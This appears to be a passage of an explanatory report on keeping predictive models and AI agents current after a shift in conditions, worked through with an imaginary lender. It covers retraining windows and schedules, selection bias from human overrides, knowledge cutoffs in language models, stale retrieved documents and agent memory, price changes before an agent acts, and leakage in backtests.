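Rotation spreads practice over more people but gives each of them less. The lender's 450 audits a month would give two specialists 225 files each, or all seven underwriters about 64 each. Two specialists would probably keep their skills up better, but they couldn't take over thousands of applications. Rotating everyone prepares more people to take over. Each change of work also requires a handover, and *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2013) gives the burden of handovers as the reason why repeated switching between manual and automatic control is a problematic long-term strategy. Rotating underwriters by the week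 would require fewer handovers than rotating them by the hour.

Notice before a handover gives people time to find out what is happening. For furniture loans, people take over when the gap in error rates reaches 7.2 points. The lender could warn the underwriters at 5.6 points, so that they can read recent files and see which kinds are going wrong. A half-hour briefing for seven people takes 3.5 hours of work, and some briefings will be unnecessary. The warning should also state the reason for the change. Johnson found the smallest and least consistent benefits when a drop in the person's performance triggered the switch, and people sometimes took such switches as criticism.

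Some processes can go wrong within seconds, too quickly to give a person notice to take over. For these, Bainbridge advised relying on an automatic response, whatever it costs. She concluded that if nobody can make that response reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process.

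## Retraining predictive models after a change

While underwriters handle more of the work, the lender can retrain its model. It has plenty of old loans to learn from, but they reflect conditions before the change, and it has few loans made since. The lender has to decide how much of the old data to keep.

### When old data still help

Suppose a lender's model has to estimate an average, in units where each observation has a noise variance of 1. The lender has 100 old observations, and the true average has since shifted by 0.2. It can pool the old data with the new or use the new data alone.

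Let a be the number of old observations, b the number of new ones, d the shift and σ² the noise variance. Using the new data alone gives no bias and a mean squared error of σ²/b. Pooling reduces the variance to σ²/(a + b), but the old data pull the estimate away from the truth by ad/(a + b). The mean squared error is the squared bias plus the variance:

[a × d ÷ (a + b)]² + σ² ÷ (a + b).

| New observations | Error with pooling | Error with new data alone |
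|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.042 | 0.100 |
| 50 | 0.024 | 0.020 |

Setting the two errors equal and simplifying shows that pooling is better as long as

d² < σ² × (1/a + 1/b).

Here that means 0.04 < 0.01 + 1/b, so the lender should pool the old and new observations until it has more than 33 new ones, then drop the old ones. If the shift were 0.1 or less, pooling would always be better.

Giving the old observations partial weight reduces the error further. The best weight for each old observation, relative to a new one, is σ² ÷ (σ² + ad²), which is one-fifth in this example. This weight gives an error of 0.033 with 10 new observations and 0.014 with 50.

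In practice, the size of the shift, d, is unknown. With 10 new observations, the measured difference between the old and new averages has a standard error of 0.33, which is larger than the shift itself. *High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns* (2024) notes that a recent change is hard to measure, even though it may be easy to date, and that there seems to be no fully satisfactory way to choose which data to use.

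Choosing which data to use is simpler after a large change. If the lender has 1,000 old loans to the tenants whose default rate jumped from 8% to 16%, new loans alone give a better estimate of the new rate than old and new loans combined once 22 new loans have outcomes. But either estimate is then typically off by about 8 percentage points, and the lender has waited a year for those outcomes.

### Ways of using old data

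| Method | What it does | When it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Expanding window | Keeps all the data | Conditions hardly change |
| Rolling window | Drops data older than a set age | Conditions change little within the window |
| Post-change window | Drops everything before the change | The change is large and its date is clear |
| Exponential forgetting | Reduces the weight of data steadily with age | Conditions change often, by small amounts |
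| Averaging over windows | Trains on several windows and averages the predictions | The date and size of the change are unclear |
| Reweighting | Gives more weight to old cases that resemble current ones | Only the mix of inputs has changed |
| Online learning | Adjusts the model after each outcome | Outcomes arrive quickly |
| Stored models | Keeps a model for each past regime | Old regimes return |

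In *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, Pesaran and Timmermann (2006) show that a forecaster should use more data from before a change if the change is small, if few observations have arrived since, or if outcomes have become noisier. They also test several ways of choosing the data on simulated series of 100 to 200 observations. One way is to estimate the date of the change and drop everything before it. Another is to try many starting dates and keep the one that would have best predicted the last quarter of the series. A third is to average the forecasts from all the starting dates.

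No method was best in every case. Estimating the date of the change worked well for large changes because they are easy to find. For some small changes, averaging without estimating the date worked better. A method that calculated the ideal amount of old data to use, much as in the example above, generally did slightly worse than dropping the old data, because its estimates of the change were too rough. Pesaran and Pick found in *Forecast Combination Across Estimation Windows* that averaging over windows usually beats using a single one.

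A forecaster can also use the data to choose the length of a rolling window. *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026) gives an example with 500 observations and a change halfway through. The average of all 500 differs from the average of the latest 250 by about half the shift. If the square of this difference exceeds a threshold, the method uses only the latest 250. In simulations reported in *Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities* (2026), choosing the window from the data could reduce forecast errors by at least 28% compared with using all the data when conditions changed, and it barely reduced accuracy when conditions were stable.

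Exponential forgetting gradually reduces the weight of older data, which avoids a sharp cut-off. If each month's data get 95% of the weight of the following month's, a loan loses half its weight in about 13.5 months. This method suits a gradual change, such as the slow spread of gig income, better than a sudden jump in rents.

Reweighting suits the lender's deal with the freelancers' website, which raised the self-employed share from 10% to 30%. Each old self-employed case gets a weight of 30/10 = 3 and every other case 70/90 = 0.78. Uneven weights make the estimates noisier, so 10,000 old cases give only about as much precision as 6,900 equally weighted ones. Reweighting can't help with the jump in rents, because the old tenants' outcomes don't reflect the new conditions, whatever their weight.

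Online learning updates the model with every outcome. A simple version for a default rate is

new estimate = old estimate + step × (outcome − old estimate),

where the outcome is 1 for a default and 0 for repayment. Suppose the true rate jumps from 8% to 16%. With a step of 0.02, the estimate reaches 13.1% on average after 50 outcomes. Once it settles, it still fluctuates with a standard deviation of 3.7 points. A step of 0.005 halves the fluctuation, but the estimate then reaches only 9.8% after 50 outcomes.

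Online learning does little for a lender that waits a year to see loan outcomes. Missed early payments can help, as they did in estimating the overall default rate. The lender can give each recent borrower a provisional outcome (a 50% chance of default after a missed early payment, 5% otherwise) and train the new model on these. Bansak and colleagues point out that if early payments don't help predict default, this method falls back to the same predictions as a model trained on the old outcomes.

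### Simple and flexible models

A flexible model can represent more complicated patterns than a simple one, but it needs more data, and therefore older data. *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* (Capponi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model's prediction error is at most a constant times the sum of three parts: the error from patterns the model can't represent, the noise from limited data, and the largest difference between current conditions and those in any period of the training window.

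In their stylised example, the true relationship is a straight line plus a slight curve, and the slope changes by η each period. A straight-line model cannot fit the curve, which adds γ² to its error. Ignoring constant factors, its best training window is η^(−1/2) periods and its error is γ² + η^(1/2). For a flexible model that can fit the curve, the best window is η^(−3/5) periods and the error is η^(2/5). The table uses γ² = 0.03.

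| Change per period | Straight-line model: window | Error | Flexible model: window | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 100 | 0.04 | 251 | 0.025 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.13 | 16 | 0.16 |

The flexible model does better than the simple one when conditions change slowly and worse when they change fast. A lender that normally uses a flexible model may therefore do better with a simple one in the first months after a shock.

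Capponi and colleagues tested the idea on the returns of 17 US industry portfolios from 1990 to 2016, using 129 predictors. Each month, their method chose among linear models and random forests (averages of many decision trees) trained on windows of different lengths. It compared two models by their errors on days held out of training, and set how far back to look by weighing noise against signs that the gap between the models had changed. All but one of the alternatives looked back over a fixed period, and the other assumed two recurring regimes with a linear model for each.

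The table gives out-of-sample R², which measures improvement over always predicting a return of zero. A negative value is worse than predicting zero.

| Method | 1990–2016 | 1990 recession | 2001 recession | 2007–09 recession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 0.049 | 0.027 | 0.125 | 0.041 |
| Looks back 32 months | 0.022 | 0.009 | 0.096 | −0.001 |
| Looks back 128 months | 0.041 | −0.031 | 0.123 | 0.035 |
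| Looks back over all history | 0.043 | −0.031 | 0.117 | 0.039 |
| Two regimes | −0.026 | −0.441 | 0.081 | −0.008 |

The adaptive method led in every recession, but in the last two it beat the best fixed period by only 0.002. Its only clear win was in 1990, over five months. The data began in September 1987, so "all history" then contained at most five months more than the 32-month period. For most of that recession, those extra months included the October 1987 crash, which may explain much of the difference between the fixed periods. The stronger argument for adapting is that a different fixed period was best in each recession, and nobody could have known in advance which one.

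Among fixed lookback windows, using all past data worked best in 2007–09. Capponi and colleagues suggest that data from an earlier crisis can resemble a new crisis more closely than data from the calm months just before it. A lender that trained its model only on the most recent three years would have dropped the earlier crisis data long before the new crisis began.

Storing a model for each regime is one way to keep that knowledge. Suppose the lender's calm-period model predicts that 8% of a group will default, while its recession model predicts 16%, and both regimes seem equally likely at first. If 14 of the next 100 loans default, the evidence favours the recession model by a factor of

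(16/8)¹⁴ × (84/92)⁸⁶ = 6.6,

which gives it a probability of 87%. A hundred outcomes are far too few to train a new model, but they can be enough to choose between two old ones. The method fails if the new regime resembles neither. It also needs enough history to train each model, and the two-regime method's dismal result in 1990 came when it had less than three years of data for its 129 predictors.

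### On a calendar or after an alarm

Retraining costs more than computing time. Suppose the lender pays $5,000 for computing and $85,000 for staff to validate and approve each new model. Suppose also that the model's error rate rises by 0.1 percentage points for every month since its last training. On 9,000 applications a month, at $500 per error, each month of age adds $4,500 to the monthly cost of errors. Retraining every T months then costs an average of

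$90,000 ÷ T + $2,250 × T

a month. The best interval is √(90,000 ÷ 2,250), or about 6.3 months, at a cost of about $28,500 a month. Retraining every month would cost $92,250, and retraining once a year $34,500.

When conditions are stable, models can go a long time without retraining. Zanotti (2025), in *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, tested ten types of model on sales of more than 43,000 retail products, with schedules ranging from weekly retraining to none for a year. Even with no retraining, accuracy generally fell by less than 5%. Retraining monthly instead of weekly often cut computing time by about 75%. *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025) found that less frequent retraining didn't make successive forecasts less stable and may have made them more stable. But Zanotti describes demand in both retail datasets as stable, without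 significant concept drift, so the results don't apply to the months after a shock.

The benefit is larger in lending data. Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, used 1.35 million loans to compare four policies over 2010–2018. They assigned a cost of 5 to retraining and 1 to recalibration, which corrects the model's probabilities without changing how it ranks borrowers. They scored ranking as the chance that a randomly chosen borrower who defaults gets a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen one who repays.

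| Policy | Average ranking score | Average error in probabilities | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 60.8% | 3.5 points | 0 |
| Recalibrate every year | 60.8% | 2.6 points | 9 |
| Retrain every year on the last three years | 66.1% | 2.5 points | 45 |
| Update when drift and errors pass set limits | 64.1% | 3.2 points | 12 |

The last policy involved one retraining and two recalibrations, which should cost 7. The reported 12 makes sense only if it includes the initial training, which the first policy's total leaves out. Rahman and Tabassum favour this policy because its results varied least from year to year, but the uncertainty intervals overlap heavily. They also chose its limits using the years they tested it on, and assumed each year's outcomes were known before the next year began.

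For the imaginary lender, retraining every year would probably be better. One retraining costs $90,000, as much as 180 wrong decisions, or 0.17% of the 108,000 ordinary applications the model decides in a year. Skipping a year's retraining makes little sense if it lowers accuracy by more than that.

Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025) generalize this comparison in *When to retrain a machine learning model*. They divide the cost of one retraining by the cost of getting every case in a period wrong, and call the ratio α. With monthly periods, the lender's α is $90,000 ÷ (9,000 × $500) = 0.02. Retraining therefore saves money if the reductions in the monthly error rate add up to more than 2 percentage points, such as half a point in each of five months.

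Their own method uses a small record of past models to forecast the error rates of the current model and of possible future ones. It retrains if doing so lowers a cautious estimate of total cost. The table shows results for predicting whether electricity prices in New South Wales would rise or fall. One unit of cost is the cost of getting every case in one period wrong.

| Rule | Retrainings when α = 0.1 | Total cost | Retrainings when α = 0.9 | Total cost |
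|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift alarm (ADWIN) | 1.0 | 2.47 | 1.0 | 3.27 |
| Fixed interval | 1.0 | 2.54 | 1.0 | 3.34 |
| Cost forecast | 2.5 | 2.24 | 0.1 | 2.69 |
| Best schedule in hindsight | 5.6 | 1.93 | 0 | 2.68 |

The alarm and the fixed interval led to one retraining regardless of its cost. That was too few when retraining was cheap and too many when it was expensive. Forecasting the cost beat every other practical method on six of seven datasets, but sometimes by a negligible amount. In a test on fake reviews, for example, its cost score was 0.1293, compared with 0.1294 for the next best method.

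A sudden shock is a good reason to retrain before the scheduled date. If the model's error rate doubles from 6% to 12%, the extra errors cost $270,000 a month, three times the cost of retraining. But an alarm doesn't provide any outcomes from the new conditions, so retraining the next day would produce almost the same model. The lender should instead respond to the alarm by collecting audits and early payment records, and retrain when it has enough of them to improve on the old model.

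Waiting also lets the lender see whether the shock has passed. Suppose defaults double from 8% to 16% for loans made during three bad months, then return to normal. Because of the label delay, the lender learns those outcomes a year later. A model trained on a 12-month window that includes them will predict a default rate of 10%, and the lender will turn away good applicants because of a shock that is over. If the lender keeps the previous model available, it can switch back.

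Retraining may not restore a model's original accuracy. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) reports a fraud-detection test that measured models by F1 score, which combines how many frauds a model catches with how many of its alerts are right. Over four periods, the score of a model left unchanged fell from 0.27 to 0.20. Retrained models scored 6% to 10% higher than the unchanged one, but their scores also fell. Fraud had become rarer, which makes it harder to catch without false alerts.

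### Outcomes shaped by earlier decisions

The lender sees repayment only for the loans it approves. When its underwriters take over from the model, they decide which loans to approve, often using information the model never receives.

Suppose 1,000 people from a struggling trade apply during a takeover. The underwriters call employers and approve the 400 applicants whose jobs seem safe, of whom 5% default. Of the 600 they decline, 25% would have defaulted. The true default rate for the trade is therefore 17%, but the lender's records show 5%, and this gap widens as the underwriters get better at choosing. If the lender retrains the model on those records and hands the task back, the model will approve everyone in the trade, because 5% is well below the lender's limit of 12%.

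The lender can correct this by approving a random 5% of the declined applicants (30 people) and counting each one 20 times in training. On average this gives the right answer of 17%, but with a standard error of almost 5 points, so the lender would have to combine several months of such loans. The lender can also record what the employers said and use that as an input. The model could then distinguish safe jobs from unsafe ones, but only if someone keeps calling employers after the task returns to the model.

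Underwriters' decisions are available at once, so a lender may train the model to imitate them instead of waiting to see who repays. The model then copies the underwriters' mistakes. If they declined many good tenants in the first weeks of a shock, out of caution or because they had no time to check the files, the model will keep declining such tenants after those reasons no longer apply. Overrides are also biased when people see only the doubtful files, because the easy ones are left out. Random audits avoid this bias, as long as the lender records which files it chose at random.

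Actions based on a model's predictions can also distort the data used to retrain it. Suppose the lender calls borrowers whose predicted probability of default is above 12% to arrange easier payments, and this cuts their default rate from 20% to 10%. A model retrained on these outcomes will predict 10% for similar borrowers, so the lender will stop calling them and their default rate will return to 20%. After the next retraining, the calls will start again. To prevent this cycle, the lender can include the call as an input to the model and predict what would happen without it. This requires not calling a small random group of borrowers.

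### Updates that make people worse at using the model

Underwriters learn from experience where a model is often wrong. An update can make the model more accurate overall and still lead to more mistakes by moving errors to files that nobody checks. Suppose an underwriter knows that the old model is bad with seasonal workers. In a batch of 1,000 files, she reviews all 100 from seasonal workers, leaving six errors in those files, and accepts the model's decisions on the other 900.

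| Applicants | Files | Old model's errors | New model's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal workers | 100 | 30 | 5 |
| Workers paid by commission | 100 | 6 | 20 |
| Everyone else | 800 | 48 | 40 |
| Total | 1,000 | 84 | 65 |

With the old model, the underwriter's reviews reduce errors from 84 to 60. If she keeps the same habits with the new one, the total is 6 + 20 + 40 = 66, so the lender gets more wrong decisions even though it paid for a better model.

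She will eventually notice, but perhaps slowly, given how little people revised their views of an AI in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues. Before an update, the lender should list the kinds of file that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, and show the list to the underwriters. The lender might also prefer a slightly less accurate model that adds no new kinds of error. For example, a model that made 15, 6 and 45 errors on the three groups would make 66 on its own, one more than the new model. But the model and the underwriter together would make only 57 if she kept her existing habits.

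Rahman and Tabassum also warn that a sharp change in a model's scores may require a lender to have its approval limits reapproved by risk committees and regulators. The escalation threshold also needs review. If 10% of ordinary applications had a risk score above the 9.6% threshold under the old model and 15% do under the new one, underwriters will receive 1,350 files a month instead of 900 at the same threshold. The lender could detect this increase in advance by running last month's applications through the new model.

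## Keeping language models and AI agents up to date

The lender can retrain its default model on its own repayment records, but it doesn't have the same control over the general-purpose language model it uses to read applicants' documents and look up lending rules. That model has little or no information about events after its knowledge cutoff unless someone supplies it.

Outdated answers can look just like correct ones. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked Meta's Llama 3.1 70B about factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood. The EU had made that level its limit in February 2024. The model applied older and less protective US thresholds and expressed no uncertainty.

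### How knowledge thins out near the cutoff

Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *FinCutBench*, measured where models' financial knowledge ends. For each month from January 2023 to September 2026, they wrote 200 multiple-choice questions about facts that first became public that month. The models answered without searching, and guessing would score 25%. The last column of the table compares the first four months with the last four months of a roughly one-year window before each model's release.

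| Model | Released | Stated cutoff | Month when accuracy reached its low level | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | April 2026 | June 2026 | 50 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | February 2026 | June 2026 | 47 points |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | October 2026 | None | June 2026 | 35 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | August 2026 | None | March 2026 | 14 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2026 | March 2026 | March 2026 | 10 points |

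Models that predate all these events fell by only 3 to 5 points on the same questions, so harder questions explain little of the drop. Qwen and Gemini averaged less than 40% over the whole window, so their scores had less room to fall, and their small drops don't show that their knowledge is fresher.

A model's accuracy can start to decline long before its cutoff. For Claude Haiku 5.5, accuracy started falling with facts from October 2025 and reached its low level in June 2026, the stated cutoff. A likely reason is that people keep writing about an event for months, and the developer collected the training text before most of that writing existed. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy is reduced over an even longer period. Pęzik and colleagues scored its answers from 0 to 2, and the average was 1.25 for events up to February 2023, 0.93 for events up to December 2024 and 0.05 after that.

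A model's description of its own knowledge is a poor substitute for a test. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B gave its cutoff as September 2021, two years before the date that Pęzik and colleagues measured. When Li and colleagues allowed "I don't know" as an answer to questions from January to September 2026, GPT-6 Astra chose it 96% of the time. Without that option, it got 54% right. If it could answer some questions and guessed the rest with a 25% chance of being right, it could answer about (54 − 25) ÷ 75 = 39% of them. A lender that escalated every "I don't know" would therefore send people many questions that the model could have answered.

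Training text also mixes different periods. In *LibEvoBench*, Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026) tested models on functions from three widely used software libraries. GPT-5.4 scored 92.0 on functions that had stayed the same across versions and 86.4 on those that had changed. For most models, accuracy on changed functions was lowest for the newest versions, and closeness to the training cutoff didn't explain this. Stating the version number in the prompt didn't help, but describing the function raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points.

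Models' answers don't always reflect older text, though. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) reports that models were only 25% to 54% as accurate on superseded medical guidelines as on current ones. A model can therefore present old information as current or current information as old, so a firm can't correct for this by assuming that every answer is outdated.

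### Retrieving newer documents

| Remedy | When a new fact takes effect | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieving documents or searching the web | Soon after publication | A search and a longer prompt for each question | The source is outdated |
| Continued pretraining | After weeks or months | Computing and renewed testing | The model loses older knowledge |
| Editing single facts | After each edit | Access to the model's internals | Related facts stay unedited |
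| An agent's own records | When the agent revises them | Checking old entries against new ones | Old entries stay in use |
| Querying a live database | Immediately | A connection and a query for each use | The value changes before the agent acts |

In retrieval, software searches for documents related to a question and adds them to the model's prompt. This works well if the documents are current. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) covers 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy in which official guidance or rules had reversed. Models followed an up-to-date document in 97% to 100% of trials.

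The models also followed outdated documents. Ahmed and colleagues took questions that a model had answered correctly unaided and added one outdated document to the prompt. Llama got 30% of these questions wrong and Qwen 37%. When the prompt also told the models to follow the document, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. Knowing more unaided gave models little protection. In a separate stress test, one outdated document overturned 74 of GPT-5.5's 83 correct medical answers.

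A model's old knowledge can also override a correct document. *Task Matters* (2025) found that models did worse when a document contradicted their stored knowledge, even on tasks that required them to rely on the document. This seems to be the smaller danger when the model is given only one source. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), four of five models followed a single text they were given at least 94% of the time.

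Besides the current date, models need to be told when old guidance stopped applying. For 50 of the reversals, Ahmed and colleagues showed models the same old document twice, first giving a current date when it still applied and then a later date when it didn't. The models' answers changed little. When the prompt stated when the old guidance had stopped applying, Qwen 72B switched to the right answer in all 50 cases. Llama 70B did so in 47 cases when the end date was in a sentence and in all 50 when it was in a table. The lender should therefore store an end date with each rule, such as "valid until March 31", along with its publication date.

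The search step also needs this information. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy whose time limit changes from 30 days to 60. Ordinary search ranks documents by similarity to the question, and the two versions are almost equally similar to it. The paper cites VersionRAG, a system that tracks versions, which answered 90% of questions correctly, compared with 58% for ordinary retrieval.

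Searching afresh for every question takes time and money, so many systems reuse stored pages. *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2026) estimates how quickly pages change, as a half-life after which half of them differ from the stored copy. If a firm accepts a 5% chance that a stored page has changed, the copy should expire after

half-life × log₂(1 ÷ 0.95) = 0.074 × half-life.

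| Type of question | Half-life of the pages | Copy expires after |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-changing | 3 hours | 13 minutes |
| Medium | 15 hours | 67 minutes |
| Slow-changing | 16 days | 28 hours |
| Timeless | 22 days | 39 hours |

These limits are stricter than necessary for most facts. Even pages about timeless questions had a half-life of 22 days, because any change to the main text counted, whether or not it altered the answer.

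### Changing the model itself

A developer can also add new knowledge to the model through continued pretraining, which resumes the original training on newer text. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) describes doing this with six models from three families, using only text from after each model's cutoff. All three families gained new knowledge, but the Llama models gained little.

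The best-known danger of updating a model is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites older knowledge or abilities. One precaution is replay, which mixes older text into the new training data. *TiC-LM* (2025) compares replay with other methods in more than 150 experiments on monthly collections of web pages.

An update may also change how readily a model answers. Pęzik and colleagues compared a Mistral model with a version that had received continued pretraining. The original refused nearly all questions about 2025, and its 15 attempts were all wrong. The updated version earned full or partial marks on 47 of 252 questions about events after the cutoff, but Pęzik and colleagues attributed its full marks to guesses and marking errors. Differences in chat training may explain why it answered more often. A firm that relies on refusals to trigger escalation should measure the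 refusal rate again after each update.

Even a newly released model can be well out of date. Claude Haiku 4.5 came out in October 2025, eight months after its accuracy reached its low level.

Knowledge editing is faster, and it changes only the internal values that produce one fact. Suppose Alder Group buys Birch Bank, and a developer edits the model so that it outputs that Alder owns Birch. *SUIT* (2025) compares a new editing method of that name with two others, and the table shows the results from 100 edits. The examples are illustrative.

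| Question after the edit | SUIT | AlphaEdit | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same fact, reworded: "Who is Birch's owner?" | 100% | 100% | 13% |
| A logical consequence: "Which bank does Alder own?" | 26% | 21% | 19% |
| A further step: "In which country is Birch's owner based?" | 50% | 48% | 26% |
| Another route to the fact: "Who owns the bank that Ms Lopez runs?" | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| An unaffected fact: "When did Birch open?" | 50% | 60% | 22% |

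An edited model could thus name Birch's new owner and still apply the old owner's lending limits. A test that covers only the edited fact would miss this. Even scores on questions about an edit's consequences may be too high, because *PropMEND* (2025) found that the answers to 31.9% of such questions in its test set appeared word for word in the edited fact. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, cites an earlier study in which putting the new fact in the prompt handled consequences better than editing the model. Retrieval is the better choice for most firms, especially as they can't edit a model they reach only through its developer's service.

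### An agent's record of its environment

An AI agent that works on a case for weeks needs a record of what it has learned, and later information can make old entries wrong without referring to them. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person who tells an assistant that she cycles to work, and months later mentions that she has broken her leg. If she then asks for a commuting plan, the assistant shouldn't suggest cycling.

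Chao and colleagues built 400 such cases and asked three questions about each. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 55% of the questions correctly. When the new information concerned the same attribute as the old, such as two home addresses, it recognised the outdated fact 92% of the time when asked directly, but answered correctly only 30% of the time when the question was worded as if the old fact were still true. An underwriter who asks an agent to "confirm the income from her current employer" could therefore get a confident summary of a job the applicant has left.

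Most systems with a separate memory did no better. *StaleBench* (2026) lists several that can retire old entries, including Zep, which tracks when facts are valid. In Chao and colleagues' test, GPT-4o-mini scored 6.0% with Zep and 8.7% without it. LightMem scored 17.8%. It retrieved the new information for 77.5% of the questions that took the old fact for granted, but still failed 99% of those. When new information arrived, LightMem marked for updating only 3.3% of the conflicting old entries it found.

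Chao and colleagues' own system, CUPMem, checks old entries as soon as new information arrives. It marks each one as active, outdated or unresolved, and also looks for entries that the new information affects indirectly. With GPT-4o-mini it scored 68.0%. The comparison between memory systems used the same model throughout, so it is good evidence for revising entries early, though today's leading models may score higher than any of those tested. The drawback is that the model has to do extra work whenever new information arrives. CUPMem also still did poorly on ordinary requests that depended on the change without mentioning it, scoring 32% and 43% on the two kinds of conflict.

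An AI agent can have a correct record of current conditions and still act wrongly. In *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), agents that didn't write out their reasoning before acting could still act unsafely, even with an accurate table of the current state in their prompt. A firm should test what its agent does after a change, as well as what it says about the change.

### When a price changes before the agent acts

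Querying a live database avoids old copies, but the answer can become outdated while the agent is working. Suppose the lender's agent buys income reports from a data provider. At 10:00 it reads that a report costs $2.00, and it starts choosing 5,000 applicants to order reports on. The provider raises the price to $3.50 at 10:06. At 10:10 the agent places an order it can't cancel, so the lender pays $17,500 instead of $10,000.

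*ChurnBench* (2026) defines a freshness error as an answer that is wrong now but was right when the system retrieved its facts. The agent's $2.00 is a freshness error. If the agent had calculated with $1.00, a price the provider never charged, the error would be in its reasoning, and newer data wouldn't fix it.

At 10:10, the time stamp on the agent's record ("$2.00, read at 10:00") shows that the price is ten minutes old. If prices expire after five minutes, the agent has to read the price again, finds that it is now $3.50 and stops. With a 15-minute expiry time, the agent would miss the change. Even with the five-minute one, it would miss a rise that came just after the second reading.

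A conditional order, such as "buy 5,000 reports if the price is at most $2.00", closes this gap. The provider's system checks the price and accepts the order in one step, so the price can't change in between. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, tested such checks on 16 kinds of database operation. When they made a change just before the agent's action took effect, 45.5% of actions without a check were unsafe. A separate check beforehand was no better, because the change came after the check.

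A check that required the record's version number to be unchanged prevented all the unsafe actions, but it also blocked 80% of the actions that were still safe. It would refuse the lender's order even if the provider had only corrected a spelling mistake in the price list. A check of the conditions that mattered prevented the same unsafe actions and blocked none of the safe ones. It took a median of 0.19 milliseconds, compared with 0.10 for the version check.

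The software should record the version number itself rather than rely on the model to report it. One small model, Phi-4-mini, gave a number that differed from the one in its prompt in 43.7% of its proposals. When the check relied on the model's number, 14.7% of decisions led to unsafe changes.

A conditional check covers only the conditions on its list. The check used by Zheng and colleagues missed all five extra hazards that they had left off its list. If the data provider kept the price at $2.00 but changed its interface to return yearly instead of monthly income, the lender's order would succeed, and the agent might treat $60,000 a year as $60,000 a month. The order should therefore also require the interface version that the agent is set up to use.

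How much checking is worthwhile depends on how often conditions change. If the price changes once a month, it will change during a ten-minute gap for about one order in 4,320. If each change causes a $7,500 loss, the average loss is $1.74 an order, which justifies an automatic check costing a cent but not $10 of an employee's time. If a shock makes the price change once an hour on average, the chance of a change during the gap rises to about 15% and the average loss to $1,150, assuming every change is a rise that causes the same loss. The employee's check is then worthwhile too.

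Many websites don't accept conditional orders. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) explains that a page can change while an agent is choosing its next click, and proposes checking for relevant changes just before the click. If the lender's agent reads the price again two seconds before ordering, the average loss during the shock falls from $1,150 to about $4.

These checks matter most before steps that nobody can undo, among which *Always-On Agents* (2026) lists payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. The paper also notes that existing tests count such an action as correct if it completes the task, even if the information behind it later proves outdated. An agent can therefore do well in those tests without making these checks.

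### Foresight or memory?

A language model tested on a past shock may already know the outcome from its training text, a problem called leakage.

Even a faint trace of the outcome can inflate the results. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, represent a leaked forecast as

(1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and w is the strength of the leak. The leak removes a share w(2 − w) of the squared error. Suppose a model would honestly give a 30% chance to a recession that did happen, a squared error of 0.49. With w = 0.5 it forecasts 65%, and the squared error falls by 75%, to about 0.12.

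The usual check for leakage, where a model has already seen the answers in training, compares the model's scores on questions from before and after its cutoff. Zhang and Stadie made the same kind of comparison for five leading models, but used only questions whose answers became known after the models' cutoffs. Four of the five did better on the earlier questions, which would normally suggest leakage, although none could have seen the answers. A model legitimately knows more about the months near its cutoff, and they prove that scores alone can't distinguish this advantage from leakage, however many questions there are.

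Two proposed methods use outside information to measure leakage. The first looks for a sudden rise in error at the cutoff, since skill without leakage should fade gradually. This test is less sensitive for a model like Claude Haiku 5.5, whose knowledge thins out over eight months. The second uses a control model that can't have seen any of the answers. Suppose the tested model's average squared error rises from 0.14 before its cutoff to 0.20 after it, while the control's rises from 0.19 to 0.23 on the same questions. Leakage then accounts for 0.06 − 0.04 = 0.02, and the tested model's corrected error before the cutoff is 0.16. The control has to be good enough to benefit from recent knowledge in the same way as the tested model, or the method overstates leakage.

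Recalling an outcome doesn't always improve a forecast. Li and colleagues asked models for companies' quarterly earnings per share. GPT-5.6 Sol recalled 87% of the figures published before its knowledge began to decline and 31% of those published after its accuracy had reached its low. But when it forecast earnings from documents available before the quarter, its errors showed no significant change relative to an older control model. In ranking US shares and funds by expected return, four models together did significantly worse in the later period. Leakage or fresher legitimate knowledge may explain the difference, and for three of the models the later period lasted only three months.

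The safest test uses events after the model's release. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that stated cutoffs are unreliable and recommends using the release date instead. For example, GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, 2026, has a stated cutoff of April 30, but its measured knowledge extends to about June, and OpenAI has disclosed that it collected some training data as late as August 6.

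The starting date for test questions can change how well a model appears to perform. *WorldReasoner* (2026) excludes questions that were already open before a model's cutoff, which lowered accuracy from 69.2% to 52.7% for one model with a recent cutoff. The documents supplied in a test can also reveal answers. *FINCOSMOS* (2026) describes programs that check the data each agent collects and fail any run that uses information from after the test date.

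### What people still have to decide

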